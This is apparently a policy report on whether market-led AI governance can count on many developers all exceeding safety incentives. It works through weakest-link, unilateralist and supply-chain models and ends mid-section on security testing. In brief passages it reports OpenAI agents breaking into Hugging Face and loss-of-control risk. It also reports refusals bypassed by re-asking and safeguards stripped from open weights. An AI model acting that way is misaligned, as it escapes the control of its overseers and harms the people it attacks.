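# Can many independent actors all meet high AI safety standards at once?

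## The assumption and the argument against it

AI governance is the laws, institutions and customs that shape how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns safety, which means preventing harm from AI systems that malfunction and from people who misuse them. Governments can pursue safety through legislation, as they do with medicines and aircraft. Under market-led governance, they leave it mainly to customers, insurers, investors, private auditors and voluntary commitments, with little binding law. The most relevant companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models, but their suppliers and the businesses that build products on their models matter too.

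Several groups argue for forms of this approach. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence can give developers a financial reason to take care. Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers opt in to certification by private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits over their users' misuse. Some developers also want a larger role for industry. Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour evolving industry practices alongside government oversight.

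None of these proposals is purely market-led. Tomei and colleagues state explicitly that they are not claiming market forces alone can protect society, and Ball wants a public commission to license the certifiers, with the power to exclude them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) moves further from market-led governance, because governments would require firms to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The argument against market-led governance applies to each proposal only to the extent that that proposal's results depend on firms choosing to do more than they have to.

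### One firm's safety budget

To make "more than they have to" precise, suppose a company is about to release a model and must decide how much to spend on testing and safeguards. Each additional $10 million prevents some expected losses. The company would bear part of those losses, through lost sales, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and everyone else would bear the rest.

| Safety spending (millions of dollars) | Losses the firm avoids | Losses everyone else avoids | Total |
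|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| Second 10 | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| Third 10 | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Fourth 10 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Fifth 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

A firm that considers only its own finances stops spending at 20 million, because the next 10 million would return only 8 million. For society as a whole, spending is worthwhile up to 40 million, and only the additional spending in the last row of the table costs more than it saves. Suppose the law requires a set of tests costing 10 million. The firm would run those tests anyway, so the law does not change its behavior.

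Over-performance means doing more for safety than an actor's own incentives and legal duties call for. If $s$ is what a firm spends on safety, $p$ is the amount its own incentives justify, and $l$ is the legal minimum, the firm over-performs when $s > \max(p, l)$. Here, the firm over-performs if it spends more than 20 million. If the law required tests costing 30 million, only spending above 30 million would count.

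Exceeding the legal minimum is therefore not enough, because a firm that spends 20 million, twice what the law requires, is still acting only in its own interest. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) calls for a market that rewards companies for exceeding a baseline standard. Such a reward would raise the figures in the "firm avoids" column, so more safety spending would pay for itself and less would depend on goodwill.

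Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that many of the people who run, invest in and work at companies care what their products do to others. They treat firms as pure profit-seekers in most of their analysis, but they call this a kind of worst case that they do not find plausible. The open question is how many firms can be counted on to do more for safety than profit requires, and how much more.

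The "everyone else" column is what economists call an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of over 8,000 vehicles for a possible brake fault. A driver might have weighed the car's safety record before buying it, but a pedestrian in its path had no part in the sale. The car's price does not reflect the pedestrian's risk unless a court or regulator intervenes.

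Suppose there are ten such firms, and whenever one raises its safety spending from 20 to 30 million, each of the other nine gains half a million, because an accident at one company frightens the customers of all ten. (This gain is part of the 14 million in the table.) A firm that makes this move alone loses 2 million, since it pays 10 million and gets back 8 million. If all ten move, each also gains 4.5 million from the other nine and ends up 2.5 million ahead. But a firm does best by staying at 20 million while the other nine move, because it gains the 4.5 million without spending anything more.

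That last firm is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. Public trust in the industry encourages free riding because it has the two features of a public good set out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025): it is available to everyone, and one user's benefit leaves no less for others.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Ten firms each spending 20 million are in equilibrium. They would all prefer that everyone spend 30 million, but that is not an equilibrium, because each firm could save money by cutting back. If they reached 30 million and stayed there without anyone forcing them to, that would be collective over-performance, which means over-performance by all, or nearly all, relevant actors at the same time.

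### What the assumption asks

Where one careless company can do great damage, market-led governance works only with collective over-performance. Critics call the assumption that this will happen "weak", meaning that it requires a great deal and has little to support it. This is nearly the opposite of the word's meaning in logic, where a weak assumption requires little and is therefore easy to satisfy.

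Collective over-performance is a demanding assumption because it requires companies to be careful at the same time, and to stay careful as the technology, the membership of the industry and the temptations change. It would not be enough for one company to act on conscience, or for every company to have a careful year if those years never coincided.

The case against relying on it has four premises.

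1. For some harms, the outcome depends on the worst performers.
2. Competition rewards less safety than is socially best.
3. Private rewards and voluntary codes do not close that gap for every actor.
4. The actors are many and varied enough that some will fall short.

The conclusion is that a plan is fragile if it needs every firm to do well. This would hold even if most firms behaved very well. The middle two premises explain why there is a gap between what firms will do and what is needed, and the first and last explain why a few firms falling short is enough to cause trouble.

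If nine developers train their models to refuse help with a cyberattack and the tenth does not, the attacker uses the tenth, so the other nine's caution does not prevent the attack. Brookings criticises voluntary AI safety codes on these grounds, borrowing from computer security the idea that one weak link can open a whole defensive perimeter. It adds that anyone with the necessary skills can alter an open-source model, so the weak link may not be a developer. Ball, who favours private governance, explains that a single failure can matter so much because software can be copied without limit, and harmful activity can therefore grow fast enough to overwhelm the defences against it. Yet many harms do not work this way. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a formal model of an AI supplier and its business customers that leaves out catastrophic risks. In this model,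 the supplier's spending on safety protects every firm that uses its AI.

**Competition.** Economists generally accept that markets reward some safety. Askell and colleagues argue that markets will reward enough of it only if companies and customers both have accurate information about how dangerous a product is, and the harm comes back to the company as lost revenue, fines or damages. They think AI meets these conditions poorly, because customers cannot inspect a neural network for safety any more than airline passengers can inspect flight software, developers do not fully understand their own systems, and much of the harm would fall on third parties.

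Rivalry then makes matters worse if being first is valuable. One company cuts its safety work to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everybody else's. The others cut theirs to catch up. Askell and colleagues describe a single equilibrium as the result, in which the companies hold roughly the places they would have held anyway, but with riskier products. OpenAI described the same problem in a statement on industry cooperation, saying that each company might prefer to compete with safe systems, but many believe they can't because a rival might reach the market sooner. The premise therefore requires companies to doubt each other, but not to be greedy.

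One reply comes from Tsoy's model, in which competition among the business customers generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. However, this benchmark does not count harm to bystanders.

**Private rewards and voluntary codes.** In the example, someone would have to make the step from 20 to 40 million profitable for the firm. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that customer demand is too weak a signal to do this when the danger falls on people who never bought the product. Courts could make the developer pay for the damage after an accident, but a company cannot pay more than it has, so Askell and colleagues expect firms to give too little weight to the largest disasters.

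Insurers could charge careless developers more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for this use of insurance but concludes that it is unlikely to happen without a carefully designed legal mandate. Similarly, one reason *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives for compulsory audits is that market forces may be too weak because externalities are unpriced.

Voluntary codes bind only the companies that opt in. Hadfield and Freedman concede this in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, although they want private bodies to do much of the checking. Because the premise is about "every actor", it allows that insurance, audits and codes may influence many firms, and denies only that they influence the ones with least to lose. Defenders of the market answer that competitors will copy developers that cut their risks, as Tomei and colleagues expect, because those developers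 win investment, better terms and contracts.

A plan that needs every developer to over-perform is less likely to succeed the more developers there are. Suppose, generously, that each of ten developers has a 90 per cent chance of over-performing in a given year, and that their choices are independent. The chance that all ten do so is about 35 per cent. With thirty developers, it is about 4 per cent. Real firms watch one another, so their choices are not independent, and the true figure could be much higher or lower in a particular year.

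Differences among the actors also weaken the assumption. Compliance costs that a large company can easily absorb can put a small one out of business. Tomei and colleagues cite research in which a 200 per cent rise in these costs takes a start-up's operating margin from 13 per cent to minus 7 per cent. The largest firms also make different choices. According to Lawfare, every major frontier developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety body. The number of relevant actors also grows over time. Ball expects any AI capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly twelve months, so people who have not joined a safety body or made any safety commitments would be able to afford it.

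Ball nevertheless offers what is probably the best answer to this premise, arguing that only a few firms build frontier systems, where new dangers are most likely to appear first, and that the practices they adopt are likely to become the benchmark for the rest.

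## When the weakest actor decides the outcome

If Ball is right that a few frontier firms set the pattern for everyone else, their care might make up for carelessness elsewhere. That depends on how separate efforts combine, and the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that the result is not always their sum. He imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. In Brooks's retelling, *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the sea floods the whole island once it tops the lowest dyke, so nobody gains by building higher than their least careful neighbour's.

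Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* draws on Hirshleifer's work to distinguish three cases, using city walls as the example. If the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, safety is a total-effort good, and one energetic builder can make up for a lazy one. If the wall's height is uneven and the defence is only as good as its lowest point, safety is a weakest-link good, because the smallest contribution sets its level. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety is a best-shot good.

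### Who sets the level of safety

Varian supposes that two agents look after one system. Agent $i$ chooses an effort $x_i$, pays $c_i$ for each unit of it, and receives a value $v_i$ if the system works. The chance that it works is $P(F)$, where $F$ is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two efforts, and each extra unit raises $P$ by less than the one before. The agent's expected payoff is

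$$P(F(x_1, x_2))\,v_i - c_i x_i.$$

Suppose two companies guard against an accident that has a 40 per cent chance of happening if neither does anything. Each unit of effort costs 1 million dollars, and each unit that counts halves the chance. The accident would cost company A 140 million and company B 30 million. If A relied only on itself, it would buy five units. The fifth cuts the chance from 2.5 to 1.25 per cent, which is worth 1.75 million to A, while a sixth would be worth less than 0.9 million. B would stop at three.

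| How efforts combine | What the companies do | Chance of an accident | Chance if they did what is best for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | A buys 5 units, B none | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| Maximum | A buys 5 units, B none | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| Minimum | Each buys 3 units | 5% | 1.25% |

When reliability depends on the sum or the maximum of the agents' efforts, A makes all the effort and B free rides. When it depends on the minimum, A makes two units less effort than it is willing to, because anything above B's three units achieves nothing. Varian shows more generally that the agent with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, $v_i/c_i$, determines the reliability of a weakest-link system, while the agent with the highest ratio determines it in the other two cases.

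Three units each is the best of several equilibria. If B does nothing, A's best reply is to do nothing too, and if B does one or two units, A's best reply is to do the same. This is an assurance problem, in which each actor will do the safe thing if it is confident that the others will, but not otherwise. Varian thinks the best equilibrium is the likely one because both actors prefer it, and he shows that they reach it if one moves first and the other can see what it did. Players also moved in turn in the laboratory games that Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. As predicted, free riding was least when the smallest contribution determined the outcome and greatest when the largest did.

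A weakest link does not by itself make cooperation hopeless. Varian finds that identical agents, choosing separately, reach exactly the level of reliability that is best for the group, however many there are. Nobody can free ride, because anyone who cuts back also lowers their own protection.

The trouble comes from differences between agents. Varian considers $n$ agents who value the system equally, at 1 each, but have different costs. The best level of effort for the group satisfies

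$$P'(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i,$$

so it depends on the average cost. The level they reach on their own satisfies $P'(x) = \max_i c_i$, so it depends on the highest cost. Since $P'$ falls as effort rises, a higher cost means less effort. If newcomers join at random from a varied population, the average cost hardly moves but the highest one creeps up, and the system becomes less reliable. A total-effort system becomes more reliable as it grows, because the agent with the lowest cost matters there. This gives the fourth premise of the argument against market-led governance, that the actors are many and varied, a firmer basis than a general suspicion of large groups.

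Varian's favorable result for identical agents also assumes that nobody outside the group is harmed. Suppose that for each unit an agent gains from a working system, bystanders gain $b$ units. The best effort then satisfies $(1+b)P'(x) = 1$, but the agents still stop where $P'(x) = 1$. Even identical firms, each confident in the others, would do too little whenever some of the harm falls on third parties.

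A willing firm can sometimes pay a reluctant one to do more. In the example, moving from three units to five would cost B 2 million and save it about 1.1 million. If A paid B the missing 0.9 million, A would still come out more than 2 million ahead. Courts can also help, depending on the liability rule. Varian finds that making a company pay whether or not it was at fault does not in general produce the right effort in a weakest-link system, but a negligence rule can. Under that rule, a court sets a level of due care, and only a company that falls below it pays. The set level also gives every company the same target, which helps them avoid the worse equilibria.

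Brooks's more basic objection to the island story is that an islander can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the inland boundary. On Brooks's island of two people, that islander walls three sides instead of two and stays dry whatever the neighbour does. This is wasteful, because the two of them build five lengths of dyke when a shared one would need four. People endangered by a careless AI developer can protect themselves in a similar way. A bank, for example, can harden its own network against attacks that someone else's model makes easier. The extent to which the weakest actor decides the outcome therefore depends partly on how well, and how cheaply, potential victims can protect themselves.

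### The odds that everyone complies

In Varian's model, agents always deliver the effort they choose, but real organisations sometimes fall short. If each of $n$ actors independently meets a safety standard in a given year with probability $p$, the chance that all of them do is $p^n$, the rule behind the earlier figure of 35 per cent for ten developers. With twenty actors at 95 per cent each, the chance is 36 per cent. At 99 per cent each it is 82 per cent, but the chance that all twenty comply for five years in a row is only 37 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance that all twenty comply in one year, each would have to reach 99.7 per cent, or roughly one lapse per actor every 390 years.

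A lapse does not always cause serious harm. If twenty actors each have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the standard in a given year, there will be one lapse a year on average. If one lapse in fifty led to serious harm, such harm would occur about twice a century. That rate might be tolerable if the harm were a leaked customer database, but it would not be if the harm were a pandemic.

AI developers watch one another, hire from the same pool of people, run many of the same tests and face the same price wars at the same time, so their lapses are not really independent. If each of twenty developers has a 95 per cent chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all twenty comply could be anywhere from zero to 95 per cent. It would be zero if they took turns lapsing, one each year, and 95 per cent if they always lapsed together.

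Suppose that in 4 per cent of years a shared cause, perhaps a flawed test on which all twenty actors rely, makes them all fail at once. In the other years they lapse independently, at a rate that keeps each one's overall reliability at 95 per cent. The chance that everyone complies in a given year is then 78 per cent, up from 36 per cent when all lapses are independent. The average number of lapses is the same, but they are concentrated in fewer years, and the chance that all twenty fail in the same year rises from practically zero to 4 per cent.

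If a single lapse is enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk is lower when firms' lapses cluster in the same years, because the same number of lapses then affects fewer years. But if society relies on the other firms to contain the damage from one firm's lapse, clustering raises the risk, because those firms are more likely to be failing at the same time. Firms that copy one another's safety practices, or hire the same contractor for the same job, make this tradeoff whether or not they mean to.

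### When several safeguards must fail

Many harms happen only if several safeguards all fail, so here multiplying the probabilities lowers the risk. Suppose a request for help with a cyberattack has to get past the model's training to refuse, a filter on its answers, and a team that watches for suspicious accounts. If each misses 10 per cent of such requests independently, only 0.1 per cent get past all three. One very good layer can also make up for any number of bad ones. If the filter missed only one request in a thousand, the total would still be 0.1 per cent even if the other two layers stopped nothing.

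Engineers have long preferred redundancy to perfection. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on American military procurement, traces the idea to John von Neumann's work on electronic components that sometimes fail. A designer could spend heavily to ensure that no component ever failed, or add spares, which are usually far cheaper. By the same reasoning, a society with enough independent safeguards would not need every developer to meet high safety standards.

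Adding layers of safeguards helps less when the layers share blind spots, as they often do. Suppose three layers each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests. If their misses were independent, only 0.1 per cent of harmful requests would get through all three. But if 2 per cent have some feature that defeats every layer, because all three learned from the same examples, then about 2 per cent get through, twenty times as many.

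People may also take less care when they know that others can make up for their failures. *Redundancy and Reliability* models a team whose system crashes only if every member fails, and where being careful lowers a member's payoff. As the team grows, each member chooses a higher chance $\alpha$ of failing, which can cancel the benefit of adding members. If care lowers a member's payoff by $-k\ln\alpha$, which satisfies the model's conditions, and a crash lowers it by $B$, then in the symmetric equilibrium for a team of $n$ members, $\alpha^n = k/B$. The chance of a crash is therefore the same for a team of ten as for a team of two. The effect is smaller with other payoff functions. A developer makes the same calculation when it releases a half-tested model because it expects its customers to add their own filters.

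### Which AI risks have a weakest link

Few real outcomes depend only on the lowest contribution or only on the highest. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) treats these as the two ends of a range, which includes "weaker-link" cases, where low contributions count for more than high ones but don't determine the outcome alone. Classifying an AI risk means judging which end of the range it is closer to.

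The risk from releasing dangerous model weights depends almost entirely on the least careful developer. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. A single company that publishes dangerous weights therefore undoes the restraint of all the others, just as one developer does when its model helps an attacker. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can strip out its safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, one of the open models that AISI tested, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. The least careful developer doesn't fully decide the outcome, because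 self-protection of the kind Brooks describes reduces the risk, and a release matters little if equally capable weights are already public.

Theft of weights also comes close to being decided by the weakest actor, since a thief needs only one copy and will look for the company that guards it worst. In *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016) analyse contests in which the defenders are as strong as their weakest member and the attackers as strong as their best. They find that there is always an equilibrium in which one of the attackers who value the prize most makes the effort. Applied to weights, this would put the most motivated thief against the least protected company. Within any one company, however, a thief has to get past several layers of defence, because an intruder who gets into the network still has to find the weights and copy a very large file out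 unnoticed. The risk is also limited to companies with a model worth stealing.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it, is the hardest risk to classify. Within a company, the risk is again layered, because training, monitoring, access limits and shutdown mechanisms would all have to fail. Between companies, it depends on how much damage one runaway system can do before others contain it. If the system could do irreparable harm alone, the least careful developer would set the risk for everyone, but if other firms can contain it, the risk also depends on their ability to do so. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the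 frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This is some evidence that outsiders can resist today's systems, but little evidence that they could resist much more capable ones. It is therefore sensible to treat loss of control as a layered risk that moves closer to a weakest-link risk as systems become more capable.

Defensive research is a best-shot good, nearly the opposite of weight release. If one laboratory discovers a reliable way to detect hidden goals in a model and publishes it, everyone has it, and failed attempts elsewhere do no harm. But everyone may wait for someone else to pay for the research. One rich actor can solve this alone if it gains enough from the result. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* calls this situation a "privileged group", the economist Mancur Olson's term, though it applies the term mainly to states. However, a discovery protects only those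 who use it, so its adoption is a weakest-link good if the danger comes from whichever developer neglects it.

Everyday product faults, such as a chatbot giving bad tax advice, mostly hurt the customers of the company that made the product. The total harm is the sum of the harm from each firm, so a large firm that halves its error rate prevents far more harm than a small careless firm can cause. Leaving these faults to the market may still produce too little safety, but it does not require all firms to perform unusually well, because a few bad firms do not ruin the result for everyone.

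### How many actors there are

The weakest-link argument is therefore strongest for a small group of severe risks, and for those Ball's point about numbers is a serious reply. Building a frontier model takes more money and computing power than almost any organisation has. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which compiled the vendors' announcements. All are closed-weight models, which users can reach only through the vendor's service. If four companies each meet a standard with 95 per cent reliability, the chance that all four do is 81 per cent, and at 99 per cent reliability it is 96 per cent. Four companies can also monitor one another closely and meet in one room.

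This reply holds as long as only four companies have the capability. Open-weight models follow closed ones, and several groups have measured how far behind they are.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research institute's findings, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by about three months on average. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. That gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For the most recent estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that the closed frontier had already reached. On 3 December 2026, he found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

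These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although private tests can overstate it if they run open models through outside providers that degrade their performance. Doubling the figure for Kimi would put it about six months behind.

For weakest-link risks, dangerous skills matter more than general ability, and the best measurements are of hacking. In mid-2026 AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Its earlier tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude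 Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that either model could break into a well-guarded company.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind. The institutes use different tests but agree that the gap is less than a year, though their results do not clearly show whether it is closing.

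A six-month lag still leaves room for harm. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Cost is hardly a barrier either. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

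More companies are also releasing open models. Nvidia and the American start-up Reflection did so in October 2026, as PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reported. The following month Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the French company Mistral published those of its Large 4, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Simply adding these firms to $n$ and recalculating $p^n$ would be a mistake, because a company whose business is publishing weights releases them as a matter of policy, and diligence at the closed laboratories does not make release less likely. After release, the relevant actors are all the people who can run the model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less.

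Only a few actors therefore have each new capability at first, but this lasts only for a while. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders who have the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. This could help a great deal against hacking, because a repaired flaw stays repaired. AISI warns against extending its results to other capabilities. For a danger with no equivalent of a software patch, a six-month delay might only postpone the harm. The small number of actors at the frontier supports a plan that uses the time to build defences, but not one that relies on four companies continuing to show restraint.

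### The most optimistic judge

The weakest actor need not be careless, poor or indifferent to the harm, as in the cases so far. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider a group whose members all want only the common good, and any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement of whether the step would do good, it will happen more often than it should, because it goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic member favours it, whatever the group thinks on average. That member is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

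Suppose that publishing a model would do more harm than good, and that several developers each estimate the net effect honestly. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation equal to the true net harm. Each developer then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be beneficial. The chance that at least one does is 58 per cent with five developers and 82 per cent with ten. This is the same $p^n$ calculation as before, with errors of judgement in place of lapses. Even a well-meaning developer that spends heavily on safety could make this error and publish.

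Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* gives as examples the introduction of rabbits to Australia and the possibility that one country might try to cool the planet on its own. It suggests that members of such a group deliberate together before acting, decide by a common procedure or defer to the others' views. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the published version of the argument, proposes a general principle that discourages acting alone. Under these remedies, when others who have thought about a release disagree with it, a developer has to hold it back even if it sincerely believes the release would help people, which is different from spending more on safety.

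Critics object that people who acted alone have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly bear out their principle. A rule of deference also has a drawback, because if every member could veto a step, the most pessimistic one would decide, and useful things would happen too rarely.

The objection is persuasive for most inventions and acts of dissent, where others can copy a success and abandon a failure. It is much less persuasive for publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies once the optimist turns out to be wrong.

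## Developers, suppliers and customers as one chain

An AI developer is part of a chain of companies, although this report has so far treated each developer as a single actor that is either careful or not. Developers rent computers, buy data and software, and hire outside firms to test their models. Other companies then adapt the finished models, build them into products and sell these to users. Harm can start at any link in the chain, and the actor that causes it is often neither the one best placed to notice it nor the one that suffers.

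| Link in the chain | What good behaviour requires | What the actor can observe | Who is harmed if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and cloud providers | Knowing their customers, refusing dangerous ones and guarding stored models | Who the customers are and how much computing they use, but rarely what their models can do | Anyone on the receiving end of a stolen or misused model |
| Data and software suppliers | Keeping tampered data and code out of their products | Their own products, but not what developers build with them | Developers and everyone further down the chain |
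| Evaluation contractors | Reporting results honestly and keeping the model inside the test | How the model behaves in tests, but little about its training | The public if they miss a danger, and outsiders if the model gets out |
| Model developer | Training, testing and safeguarding the model, and telling customers its limits | Training, test results and use of its own service, but not use of downloaded copies | Customers and third parties |
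| Firms that adapt the model | Testing again after each change, since further training can weaken safeguards | Their own changes, but not the original training data | Their customers and third parties |
| Firms that deploy it | Choosing suitable uses, supervising the system and reporting faults | Real use and its results, but not the model's inner workings | Users, and people about whom the system helps make decisions |
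| End users | Checking important answers and not misusing the system | The answer in front of them | Themselves and anyone affected by what they do |

*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a tool that looks for lung cancer in X-rays and uses another company's voice-recognition model to add the doctor's spoken comments to the report. If the voice model drops the word "no" from "no sign of cancer", the hospital may notice the error and the tool's maker can trace it to the voice model. But only the company that supplied the model can retrain it, and that company knows nothing about the patient. Brown says a small firm selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or skill to fix such problems, and wants regulators to require ways of passing information up and down the chain. Without them, even a conscientious supplier may not know that its model has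 failed.

Developers also depend on a lot of software written by others. Caffe, a common framework for building AI systems, relied on more than 130 other software libraries, according to an analysis that Brown cites. A fault in any of them can affect the companies that build on it. On 31 March 2026, attackers compromised Axios, a code library used by many developers, including OpenAI. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed its users' data or altered its software, but still had to update its security certificates and require all its Mac users to update their apps.

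### When a precaution depends on someone else's

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies situations like this, in which a danger can enter through one actor and harm another. In its main example, two airlines decide whether to screen luggage. Screening protects an airline from dangerous bags that it checks in itself, but not from those transferred from the other airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London.

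Let $p$ be the chance that an airline without screening loads a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and $q$ the chance that it passes one on to the other airline. An explosion costs the airline $L$, and screening costs $c$. Kunreuther and Heal set $p = 0.2$, $q = 0.1$, $L = 1000$ and $c = 185$. These risks are absurdly high for a real airline, but they keep the arithmetic simple. One airline's expected costs are then:

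| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not |
|---|---|---|
| **This airline screens** | 185 | 285 |
| **This airline does not** | 200 | 280 |

If the other airline screens, this one should too, because screening costs 185 and not screening costs 200. If the other does not, this airline's expected cost is 285 with screening (185 plus an expected loss of 100 from transferred bags) and 280 without it (200 for its own bags plus 80 for transferred ones), so it saves 5 by not screening. The loss from transferred bags is only 80 when the airline does not screen because the model counts only one explosion, and in 20 per cent of cases the airline's own bags have already caused it.

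There are two equilibria. Both airlines screen and pay 185 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 280. In general, this happens when

$$pL(1-q) < c < pL,$$

which here means a screening cost between 180 and 200. Below 180 each airline would screen whatever the other did, and above 200 neither would. This is another assurance problem, but a milder one than the island's dyke. Screening is still worth 180 to an airline with a careless partner, whereas building above a careless neighbour's dyke is worth nothing.

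With more airlines, a few can tip the rest. Suppose there are $n$ airlines, and $m$ of the others do not screen. By Kunreuther and Heal's reasoning, screening is worth

$$pL\left(1-\frac{q}{n-1}\right)^m$$

to an airline. With ten airlines and the same figures as before, it is worth about 181 when nobody else screens, which is not enough to justify paying 185. But once three airlines screen, it is worth 187 to each of the other seven, so they all do it. The first three need very little persuading. The first would lose about 4 by moving alone, the second about 2 and the third almost nothing. A subsidy of less than 7 in total would therefore save each of the ten airlines about 90.

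This is encouraging for market-led governance, because a few firms can sometimes bring many others with them. But tipping works this well only because the airlines are alike. If screening cost one of the original two airlines 210, that airline would never screen, and the other, whose cost is still 185, would not either. In a group of ten, one such holdout would not stop the other nine from screening, but each of them would still face about a 1 per cent chance of receiving a bomb from it. Heal and Kunreuther later worked out conditions under which tipping still occurs among actors who differ. Even if tipping gets nearly everyone to take care, that is not enough where a single holdout can cause a catastrophe.

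### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer reached a related result about production in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). He took the name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although thousands of other parts worked. In a simplified form of his model, a product that would be worth $V$ if every step went perfectly has an expected value of

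$$V \times r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_n,$$

where $r_i$ is the reliability of step $i$. Because the reliabilities multiply, extra care at one step cannot make up for a failure at another.

A firm also has less reason to take care when its partners are careless, as in the airline example, because its care then adds less value. Suppose a developer can raise its reliability from 90 to 99 per cent, and its product depends on four other firms. If each of those firms is 99 per cent reliable, the improvement is worth 8.6 per cent of $V$. If each is only 80 per cent reliable, it is worth 3.7 per cent.

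Kremer's model also predicts that careful firms will work with other careful firms. Suppose one developer and one contractor are each 99 per cent reliable, and another developer and contractor are each 80 per cent reliable. If like pairs with like, one pair succeeds 98 per cent of the time and the other 64 per cent. If they mix, each pair succeeds 79 per cent of the time. Pairing like with like produces more successes overall, so a careful developer can outbid a careless one for the better contractor.

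That arrangement is good for the careful developer's customers, but it doesn't make the public any safer if either pair's failure would be a catastrophe. The chance that both pairs succeed is 63 per cent under either arrangement, because it is the product of the same four probabilities. Good firms can protect their own products by choosing good partners, but the firms they turn away still have to work with someone.

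Kremer assumes that every step is essential, but AI developers usually have some safeguards that can catch other people's mistakes. Security testing in 2026 showed how several of these safeguards can fail together.

### The security tests of 2026

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. The model tries to break into a fictional company's computers, usually without the public version's safeguards, because the developer wants to measure everything the model can do. Many developers hire specialists for this. One is Irregular, an Israeli start-up with roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*.

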